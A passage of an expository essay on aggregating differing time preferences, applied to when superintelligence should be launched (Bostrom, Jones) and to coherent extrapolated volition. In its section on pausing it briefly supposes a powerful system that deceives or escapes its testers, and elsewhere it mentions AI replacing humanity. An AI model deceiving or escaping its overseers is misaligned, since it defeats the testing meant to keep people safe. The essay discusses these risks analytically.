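The later survey found more agreement than its range of answers suggests. More than three-quarters of the experts would accept a rate of 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. But 100 units a century from now are worth 37 today at 1% and about 5 at 3%, so people at the two ends of that interval would still value the distant future very differently.

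The most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, as Ramsey had argued, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Experts often recommended overall discount rates that differed from what Ramsey's formula would give using their own answers, and many explained that the formula leaves out things they care about, such as uncertainty and fairness between generations.

A newer paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Mongin would ask how much weight such agreement deserves, since the villagers in his example also agreed on a bridge for different reasons. Drupp and his co-authors mention a related dispute over who should choose the discount rate. Some economists want a more democratic process, while others want specialists to have a leading role. This is again Baum's question about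 standing.

### Two rates in one population

Now suppose that people do choose how to discount future welfare, but disagree. The patient half of the population discounts it at 1% a year and the impatient half at 5%. A utilitarian who adds up what a future benefit is worth to each half today will in effect average their discount factors.

| Years from now | Value of 1 unit to the patient group | Value to the impatient group | Average | Collective rate |
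|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.79% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 2.14% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.68% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.00006 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

The collective's discount rate is lower for the more distant future, because the impatient group places almost no value on welfare that far ahead, so the patient group determines the average.

Suppose this population can have 100 units of welfare in year 50 or 120 units in year 60, perhaps because ten more years of testing would make a technology more useful. Today, the 100 units are worth 34.8 and the 120 units are worth 36.2, so the collective chooses to wait for the 120. In year 50, the 100 units are worth the full 100, while the 120 units are still ten years away and worth only 91, so the collective takes the 100 instead.

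The patient group prefers the 120 units throughout, and the impatient group prefers the 100. The collective preference changes because the impatient group's stake grows over time. Fifty years ahead, that group cares little about either option. As the date approaches, it cares more, and its preference for the earlier benefit shifts the average toward that option. The collective would switch to the earlier benefit in year 22, with 28 years still to go.

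Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this result holds generally. If people value each year's benefits in the same way but discount at different rates, every weighted sum of their welfare that includes at least two of those rates is present-biased, meaning that it favours earlier benefits more strongly when they are close than when they are far away. Over very long periods, its discount rate approaches the lowest rate in the population. If people's yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the collective values a benefit $t$ years away at $1/(1+t)$ of its present value. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and usually attribute it to a weakness in individuals, but here it appears in a group whose members all discount at constant rates.

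### When a collective must follow one member

If the collective instead averaged the two rates and always discounted at 3%, it would never reverse itself, but it would sometimes reject a plan that everybody wants. One example is a project that yields 10 units now, loses 100 in year 50 and yields 200 in year 100.

| Rate | Value of the project today |
|---|---|
| 1% | +23.1 |
| 5% | +2.8 |
| 3% | −2.4 |

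The impatient group favors the project for its immediate gain and gives little weight to what comes later, while the patient group favors it for the large gain at the end. At the average rate of 3%, the cost in the middle outweighs both gains together, so a planner who used that rate would reject a project that both groups support.

Jackson and Yariv generalised this in the published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015). They consider people who share one stream of benefits over time, each discounting at a constant rate. They require the collective to respect unanimous preferences, and to keep the same ranking of any two options when both are postponed equally. If the collective's ranking is also mathematically smooth, it must discount at the rate of one of its members. And if members with the same rate have the same tastes, the collective must adopt one member's preferences entirely.

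The proof rules out every other rate. A collective more patient than all its members would make sacrifices for the future that all of them reject, and one less patient than all of them would refuse sacrifices that all of them support. If the collective's rate lies between two members' rates, it is possible to construct a project like the one above, with gains at the beginning and end and a cost in between. A constant average rate can look harmless because this problem does not arise in a choice between single benefits at two dates.

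An earlier paper, Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), reaches a similarly strict result. If social welfare respects unanimity, ignores the past and is consistent over time, it must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. If its ranking of options must also stay the same when all of them are postponed equally, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber allows each person a separate stream of benefits, whereas Jackson and Yariv assume that people share at least some benefits, as they share the pace of a technology.

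The theorem leaves open which member the collective should follow. A government could pick the person with the median rate, which sounds less like dictatorship. It would then never reverse itself or overrule a unanimous public. But other people's rates would matter only for determining who is in the middle, so if everyone above the median became twice as impatient, the government's policy would stay the same.

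Majority voting alone would not produce this result. Jackson and Yariv describe three people who divide a shared resource over three periods. One cares only about the first period, one halves the value of each later period, and one doesn't discount at all.

| Plan | Benefits in each period | No interest in later periods | Halves each period | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | **17.5** | 30 |
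| Late gain | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | **31** |
| Early gain | 12, 4, 13 | **12** | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three people prefer the late gain to the even plan, two prefer the even plan to the early gain, and two prefer the early gain to the late gain. The person in the middle does not get her way here, although the median citizen did when people voted on how many years to delay. When people vote on whole schedules of benefits, a majority can form around any of them.

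Jackson and Yariv point out a resemblance to Mongin's work on beliefs, with future years in place of uncertain events and discount factors in place of probabilities. The resemblance suggests a way around the problem, because Mongin denied that the Pareto principle should apply when people agree for opposing reasons. The two groups that favour the project have opposing reasons, since one wants it for the first year and the other for the last. Some economists accordingly keep a constant discount rate and weaken the Pareto principle. Weakening it is harder to defend here than in the case of the duellists, at least one of whom was mistaken about his chances. A discount rate is not a forecast, so both groups can be entirely right about what they will get.

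### An experiment with planners

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose on behalf of others who discount the future at different rates. Each of the 60 subjects made 38 choices for a group of three. To keep the subjects' own impatience from affecting their choices, the researchers assigned each group member a discount factor and converted "later" payments into smaller amounts of cash, so nobody had to wait. At the end of each round, every subject received the amount that another subject's choice gave to one of the three group members.

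In one pair of choices, each period of delay reduced a payment's value to one-fifth for the first member and to nine-tenths for the second. The third member's payoff never varied.

| Choice | Payoffs to the first two members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 units at once | 105 and 105 | **210** |
| 160 units one period later | 32 and 144 | 176 |
| 105 units after one period | 21 and 95 | 116 |
| 160 units after two periods | 6 and 130 | **136** |

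A planner who adds up payoffs takes the earlier payment in the first two rows and the later payment in the last two. More than a third of the subjects made this pair of choices. Across all choices of this kind, three-quarters of the 60 subjects were present-biased and only one was consistent. About a third chose as though they cared only about the total, while the rest also disliked inequality to some degree.

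A careful utilitarian would have answered in the same way, so these results shouldn't be read as a failure of willpower. Millner and Heal also object that the experiment tested only whether people rank postponed options as they rank immediate ones. No subject made a plan, lived through its first period and then decided whether to keep to it. The results show that people who choose for a mixed group don't apply one constant discount rate, but not that they would abandon their plans.

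### Ways to stop the reversals

The population could bind itself by signing a contract today for the 120 units in year 60, so that it can't take the 100 units in year 50. Jackson and Yariv note that any group that takes account of more than one member's preferences must either use some such device or put up with reversals. But the contract gives people in year 0 authority over people in year 50. They would justify it by weighing the two groups equally, yet from year 22 onward the same equal weighing favors breaking it. It is not obvious why the judgment made in year 0 should prevail, especially when many of the people bound by the contract had no part in signing it. A powerful AI might well enforce such a contract better than any constitution could. Freedman's imagined AI from 1956, still enforcing that year's values, shows why this is not purely an advantage.

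Millner and Heal prefer to change the weights with the calendar. They argue that the impossibility theorem runs together two separate demands. Time consistency means that the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow. Time invariance means that the collective compares "now" with "ten years from now" in the same way whatever the date. A collective that takes account of several discount rates can't have both, but it can have the first if it gives up the second. To do so, it must give group $i$, with starting weight $w_i$ and yearly discount factor $d_i$, a weight in year $t$ of

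$$\frac{w_i\,d_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j\,d_j^{\,t}}.$$

The impatient group's weight falls from a half to about an eighth by year 50. With these weights, 120 units in year 60 are worth 104 units in year 50, so the collective keeps to its plan and waits. By year 100, the impatient group's weight is only 2%.

To defend this, Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves most of hers. Ten years later, a planner who always weighs the sisters equally and ignores the past would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. If we consider each sister's welfare over the whole period, Ada's declining weight reflects her choice to have more of it early. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), in which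 weights that shift in this way often fitted the data well, while a single fixed rate fitted badly. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, likewise represents a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions instead of a single one.

The example of the twins supports the rule less well when the population changes. Someone born in year 50 who discounts at 5% would join a group with an eighth of the weight, without having enjoyed anything in the first 50 years. Even the original members of the impatient group might complain if they accepted a low weight later but got no early benefits in return. The rule also needs a starting date. For the twins this is the day of the inheritance, but a society has no such day, and choosing an earlier starting date would leave the impatient with less weight now. Millner and Heal think that equal treatment of dates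 describes decisions by successive generations better than their rule does.

*Time consistent institutional design* proposes that institutions choose plans that remain undominated at every date, even if those plans are never optimal. This makes consistency easier to achieve but may leave a great deal undecided. If an option is dominated only when everyone prefers another, then neither the 100 units nor the 120 units dominates the other in any year, because each has a group that prefers it.

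Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, starts from the planners' own doubts. His planners each have a view about how to discount, but they admit that they may come to hold a different one. A planner of this kind gives some weight to the judgements she might make later, including those she now rejects. Suppose one planner discounts at 1% and another at 5%, and each sees a 2% chance every year of coming round to the other's view. Let $u$ be this year's welfare, $V_1$ and $V_2$ the planners' valuations of the whole future, and $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ the valuations they would give next year. Then

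$$V_1 = u + \frac{0.98\,V_1' + 0.02\,V_2'}{1.01}, \qquad V_2 = u + \frac{0.02\,V_1' + 0.98\,V_2'}{1.05}.$$

The valuations in each later year contain the same mixture. Either planner's valuation today of a benefit a century away therefore reflects a hundred rounds of mixing, which remove most of the original difference in rates. The planners still discount at 1% and 5% over one year, but at 2.0% and 2.9% over a century, and both rates approach 2.2% over longer periods. Millner proves that planners of this kind always agree on the long-run rate, whatever rates they start with.

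A unit of welfare a century from now is still worth 2.4 times as much to the patient planner as to the impatient one, compared with 49 times if neither had any doubts. The proposal can still produce reversals, too. If the collective averages the two planners' discount factors, it takes the 100 units whether it decides today or in year 50. But if the later benefit is 130 units instead of 120, it plans to wait and then changes its mind, as before.

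The long-run rate is also not much of a compromise when planners' doubts are small. With a 0.1% chance of conversion each year, the rate falls to 1.1%, and it approaches the lowest rate that any planner started with as the chance approaches zero. A planner who is nearly certain that 5% is right must then discount the distant future at close to 1%. She might accept that as a consequence of humility. Ramsey would object for a different reason, because if he was right that pure time preference comes from a weak imagination, the chance that he might one day succumb to it gave him no reason to start discounting now.

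## Setting the speed of AI development

Deciding how fast AI should advance requires forecasting the danger, forecasting what a delay would achieve, and choosing whose losses count. Bostrom (2026) combines these in a series of models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today matter. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it.

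The simplest model offers two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, better medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is $x$, launching gives people more expected years than never launching when

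$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. A patient who would rather have a dangerous operation today than none might still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon.

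### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the risk over time. The risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, so it is $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate $m_0$ of 1/40, which would fall to $m_1$, or 1/1,400, after a successful launch. The expected years of life from a launch at time $t$ are

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

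The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest at

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if this number is negative. The formula gives the following delays, in years.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
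|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | none | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and can be pointless if it improves very slowly. If a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 1% a year, people should launch at once. Waiting a year would lower the risk only from 50% to 49.5%, and about 2.5% of people would die of other causes in the meantime. Half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, but waiting would still lose more lives than it saved.

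Discounting can make the best launch date earlier or later. Suppose the risk is 60% today and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. If life after the launch is longer but no better, the best delay is about 11 years without discounting and 13 years with a 3% discount rate, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the best delay from about 11 years to between eight and nine, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for a better life.

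People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would stake their life on a coin toss that could double their remaining years. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. On that scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This would lower the break-even risk in the simplest model from 97% to about 93%. In the timing models, it makes the best delays somewhat longer, but in most cases not very long.

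### Moving quickly and then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a constant rate, although assuming so simplifies the mathematics. Researchers today have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, they could test it directly and use it in their work. He therefore divides the wait into the years before such a system exists and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely.

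In Bostrom's model, safety improves very rapidly for the first weeks or months of the pause and quickly for about another year. Progress then slows to roughly its pre-pause pace for several years, and after that becomes very slow. For many initial levels of risk, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases it is also best to speed up development before the pause, so that researchers reach the most productive period for safety work sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

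This advice depends on safety work becoming much more productive once the dangerous system is available. Someone who expects that system to deceive or escape its testers could accept the rest of the model but want the long delay to come before anyone builds it. A developer could also hurry through the first stage on the promise of a pause, then find that competitors or investors won't allow one.

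The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If near-superintelligent systems spread biological weapons or provoked a war, the best pause would be shorter. Progress against ageing would make it longer. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of death than they would face in ten years under present conditions.

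In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, letting the results decide when to launch is better than fixing a date, because people can launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, provided those in charge are willing to act on bad news.

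Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, and nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move development to less careful countries, or shift it from companies to the military. Progress might also be explosive after a pause if computer hardware kept improving during it. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but leads are currently only a few months. A worldwide ban could last much longer, with a greater danger of becoming permanent.

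### Identical beliefs and different delays

Bostrom's averages conceal a conflict between people who agree on every fact. A simpler model makes this easier to see. Suppose people care only about living to see a safe launch. They die at a yearly rate $m$ while they wait, and the launch risk $p$ falls at a continuous rate $s$. If the launch comes after $t$ years, their chance of reaching a safe one is

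$$V(t)=e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-st}\right).$$

A slightly longer wait costs them $m(1-p)$, the rate at which people die who would otherwise have reached a safe launch. It gains them $sp$, the rate at which the danger falls. They should keep waiting as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when the two are equal:

$$sp=m(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m}{m+s}.$$

Without discounting, Bostrom's model gives the same result in the limit where life after a safe launch is incomparably better than life before it.

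Suppose the risk is 60% today and $s$ is 10% a year. People with ten expected years left have an $m$ of 1/10, so they want to launch when the risk has fallen to 50%, after about two years. People with 40 years left want to wait 11 years, until the risk is 20%. People with 60 years left want to wait 14 years, until it is about 14%.

Someone who takes an impersonal view worries about the end of humanity, regardless of who is alive at the launch. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year ($m$ = 0.001), the launch should wait about 41 years, until the risk from launching is just under 1%. The table shows each group's chance of reaching a safe launch after each delay.

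| | Launch now | 2 years | 11 years | 14 years | 41 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with 10 years left | 40.0% | **41.7%** | 26.6% | 21.0% | 1.6% |
| People with 40 years left | 40.0% | 48.4% | **60.8%** | 60.0% | 35.5% |
| People with 60 years left | 40.0% | 49.2% | 66.6% | **67.5%** | 50.0% |
| Humanity | 40.0% | 50.8% | 79.2% | 84.0% | **95.0%** |

For people with 40 years left, the impersonal choice is worse than launching immediately. People with 60 years left have preferences much closer to theirs, and either group would lose less than one percentage point by accepting the other's preferred date.

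If the three groups of living people are equally large, a majority vote between delays selects 11 years, the delay the median group prefers. The delay that maximizes the sum of everyone's chances is about eight years, because an 11-year delay greatly reduces the chances of the people with the least time left.

### The old, the poor and the worse off

Bostrom similarly concludes that old and sick people should be more inclined to hurry, because they have less time to wait. Poor people may also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. These conclusions concern people's own interests, which may differ from what they say they want. A grandmother may prefer a slower pace for her grandson's sake, and the grandson a faster one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns for relatives might roughly cancel out.

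People with more years left to live might be more willing to wait for advanced AI. According to Bostrom, people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but the age difference makes the gap in average remaining years much smaller.

Many approaches to public policy are prioritarian, meaning they give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If people with few years left count as worse off, this weighting favours an earlier launch. In the example, giving double weight to the people with ten years left shortens the delay that maximises the sum from about eight years to between five and six. Giving double weight to the people with 60 years left instead would lengthen it to between nine and ten.

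Bostrom disagrees with one possible argument for the second set of weights, that the young have had less life so far. He imagines a child of 10 and an adult of 20 with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the child has a stronger claim to the medicine just because the child has lived fewer years.

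He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries, if recent trends continue, people who are now about 80 will have the shortest total lives. Children will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. Giving priority to shorter lives would therefore favour a faster launch there. In poor countries, where more infants die, he doesn't think the answer is obvious.

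The idea that a life is complete at about 70 gives the strongest support to the young. On that view, old people have little to gain from superintelligence, while young people could lose important decades, so the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that people find this idea appealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

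The argument that giving priority to the worse off favours faster development depends on who receives the benefits. Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that people in the leading country, or those who own the technology, would gain much more than others. Poor people would face the full danger of the launch immediately, and if treatments for ageing reached them decades late, many would die before they benefited.

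### Objections to the timing models

Bostrom's critics mostly object to his counting quality-adjusted years of life. Ordinary people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. An estimate of quality-adjusted years ignores most of this. Some critics also point out that many people find the prospect of living for centuries repellent.

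Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters. It might be part of a more complex view, or one party in a "moral parliament", so its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Climate policy and nuclear waste storage show some concern for later generations.

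Modest concern for future generations would change the answer a great deal. Suppose people with 40 years left would give up a tenth of their best chance of reaching a safe launch for the sake of those generations. They could then wait about 21 years instead of 11, and the risk at launch would be 7% instead of 20%. Near the date that maximizes a person's own chance, waiting longer lowers that chance only slightly, so even a weak preference for humanity's survival is enough to favor a delay that greatly reduces the risk.

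Another critic pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could continue the human race. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and that he had not called it an acceptable risk. He added that actively killing people might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected consequences were the same. The critic was not satisfied, because very high risks can also be acceptable under the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the formula gives a best delay of about nine years, after which the risk is still 32%.

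The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Several critics feared something worse, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. In the simple example, suppose a failed launch would be as much worse than death as a safe launch would be better than death. People with 40 years left should then wait until the risk falls to 10% instead of 20%, and their best delay would rise from 11 years to 18.

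Others asked why people who want longer lives should have to gamble on superintelligence, when they could invest in medicine for ageing or preserve people's brains for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a longer delay better for people alive today. But he thought few people would adopt brain preservation, even if it already works, and that research on ageing has been slow. His models include lower death rates but don't estimate how likely those rates are without superintelligence. The best launch date could change a lot if medicine for ageing is likely to arrive within 20 or 30 years.

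### When future generations count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) examined technological delay from an impersonal perspective. If advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, every year of delay would lose a vast amount of possible welfare. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should try above all to make technological development safe, even though this loss seems to favor speed.

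If the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of it, while extinction loses nearly all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of roughly ten million years. Bostrom thought utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of this conclusion. His 2026 models show how much the conclusion can change when most of those people would die during the delay.

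The simple example gives a delay of only 41 years on the impersonal view because humanity might die out from another cause while it waits. If that background risk were 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, the best delay would be about 64 years. The rate of safety progress matters much more. If the launch risk fell by only 1% a year, the best delay on the impersonal view would be about 189 years. At that rate, all three groups of living people would want to launch at once, because their members would be more likely to die waiting than to benefit from the slow improvement in safety.

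Some utilitarians reject the impersonal argument for delay on different grounds. An AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the future empty. If the members of that civilisation were conscious and lived well, the main victims of human extinction would be the people alive at the time, which would weaken the case for making them wait. This argument would need evidence that such an AI would have experiences worth having, and anyone who values human relationships or culture for their own sake could still regard the replacement as a disaster.

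### Growth against the risk of extinction

An economist's model of the same choice gives much lower acceptable risks unless AI also helps people live longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise the growth of consumption to 10% a year, about five times the usual rate in the United States, but would bring a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. A planner should keep using it until

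$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly extinction risk, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Their consumption is about $40,000 a year, so $v(c)$ is currently about 6. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so $v(c)$ rises until it reaches the ratio of growth to risk, here 10.

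How long the planner should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which is $\eta$ in Ramsey's formula for discounting. If $\eta$ is 1, $v(c)$ rises slowly, and the planner should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction during that time. If $\eta$ is 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the planner should not use it at all for either value of $\eta$.

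Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either causes extinction immediately or raises growth permanently. He calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking, with and without a medical benefit that halves the yearly death rate and so extends life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also considers an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite.

| $\eta$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
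|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\eta$ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption adds little, because wellbeing approaches an upper limit. Longer lives make a large difference because the extra years offset deaths. This helps explain why so much danger is acceptable in Bostrom's models. They assume a much larger gain in lifespan, and they estimate that extra years lose value far more slowly than Jones considers for consumption.

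In Jones's model, rich and poor people can also disagree about whether to use the AI even when they agree about the risk. If $\eta$ is 2, growth is 10% and the yearly extinction risk is 2%, the planner should use the AI only while $v(c)$ is below 5. An average American has a $v(c)$ of 6 and would refuse, while someone who consumes half as much has a $v(c)$ of 2.5 and would accept.

Whether caring more about the future makes Jones's planner more careful depends on whether AI extends lives. If it doesn't, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, much as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest. If it does, the benefit reaches every later generation, and the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy eventually doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk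 of extinction for that gain.

This result depends on giving the planner only two choices, using the AI now or never using it. If the planner could wait a century for a safer system, humanity would miss out on longer lives only during that century. Jones acknowledges that delay and spending on safety might be better options. He also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would not accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

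*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had led the program to select the best policy among nearby options instead of the best overall. With the error fixed, pausing was optimal in some cases. A government relying on such a model could have rejected a pause because of a programming mistake, even if everyone had agreed on the values and forecasts.

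### Why a poll majority is not yet a policy

The result of a poll on how fast people want AI to develop can depend on how the question is worded, even though polls seem to offer a simpler way to find out. This would happen in a poll of equal numbers of people with 10, 40 and 60 years left to live, who all accept the forecasts in the example and want the best chance of reaching a safe launch.

| Question | Answer yes |
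|---|---|
| Should the launch wait at all? | Everyone |
| Should it wait at least 5 years? | Two-thirds |
| Should it wait at least 12 years? | One-third |

A newspaper and an opponent of slowing down could both report the public's views accurately, the first citing unanimous support for slowing down and the second citing the two-thirds who reject a 12-year delay.

A question about principles could mislead people further. Many would probably agree that nobody should launch superintelligence until it is safe. If "safe" means a 1% risk, the launch in the example would have to wait 41 years. People with ten years left would almost certainly die before then, and people with 40 years left would have done better by launching today. Both groups might still support the delay for the sake of later generations, but the pollster would need to ask them about that choice.

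Support for a slowdown can also depend on what other countries do. Suppose 70% of people favour a slowdown, but four in ten of those supporters want one only if rival countries slow down too. Then only 42% of the public support acting alone. The 70% figure is therefore evidence of support for a slowdown under a treaty, but not for a national pause without one. A national sample also doesn't measure the views of people in other countries.

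People may also favour a slowdown for different reasons, such as extinction risk or job losses, and those reasons support different laws. Bostrom warns that people may misunderstand their own interests or give the answer they think sounds respectable. A better survey would ask separately about the risk today, the risk after a delay, the losses people would accept, and what they would want if other countries refused to join.

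### The dispute over pacing in 2026

The same difficulties came up in the public argument about speed in 2026. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and President Trump resisted calls for a general slowdown.

People on either side of such a dispute can say they want AI to be safe and its benefits to arrive soon. In the simple example, a person with 40 years left to live who accepts the 60% risk estimate wants to wait 11 years. If she thought the risk was only 15%, she would launch immediately. She would also launch immediately if she kept the 60% estimate but thought safety work would reduce the risk by only 1% a year, or if she expected a less careful rival to use the delay to take the lead. Evidence about current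 systems might change her mind in the first case, evidence about safety research in the second, and an enforceable agreement with the rival in the third.

Supporters of a slower pace may be just as divided. One might want a few months for outside experts to test each new system, and another might want no superintelligence for 40 years. They could sign the same letter and then oppose each other when a government proposed an end date for the delay.

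## Extrapolating people's preferences before combining them

People who support the same slowdown but disagree widely about how long it should last might agree on a length if they knew more and had longer to think. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what people would want after learning and reflecting, and act on those wishes instead of their present ones. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligence, assuming its builders already knew how to give it a goal that it would keep.

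### What Fred asks for and what he wants

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His decision is for box A, while his volition is for box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B and hands him box A follows his instruction without helping him.

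Fred's goal was fine and only his policy was wrong, so a single fact is enough to correct him. Harder questions need more than that, and the proposal has the AI ask what people would want if four things were true of them:

- **They knew more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They thought faster.** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
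- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, the plan would horrify him, so his volition does not include it.
- **They had grown up farther together.** People form their views in company, so the AI should also predict how they would influence one another.

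The last condition conflicts with Rousseau's advice that citizens should not confer before they vote. Yudkowsky wants to include the social influences that make people kinder, but the same influences can spread mistakes and make people's agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

The AI uses three measures to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the person's wishes are, as when there is a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. He would need years of education before he could say how to design an AI, and he might find some wishes of a far wiser Fred incomprehensible.

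### How much agreement the AI would need

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Wishes also count for more when they belong to a settled philosophy. This avoids a fault of majority voting, which ignores how much people care. But the AI has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which Arrow thought nobody could do, and the essay gives no formula for weighing the strength of a wish against the number of people who share it.

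Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose the AI predicts, with 80% probability, that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The amount of agreement required also depends on how specific the aim is, so the AI needs a great deal to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures but little to rule such a range out.

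When the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If people's wishes are too scattered or contradictory to extrapolate at all, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

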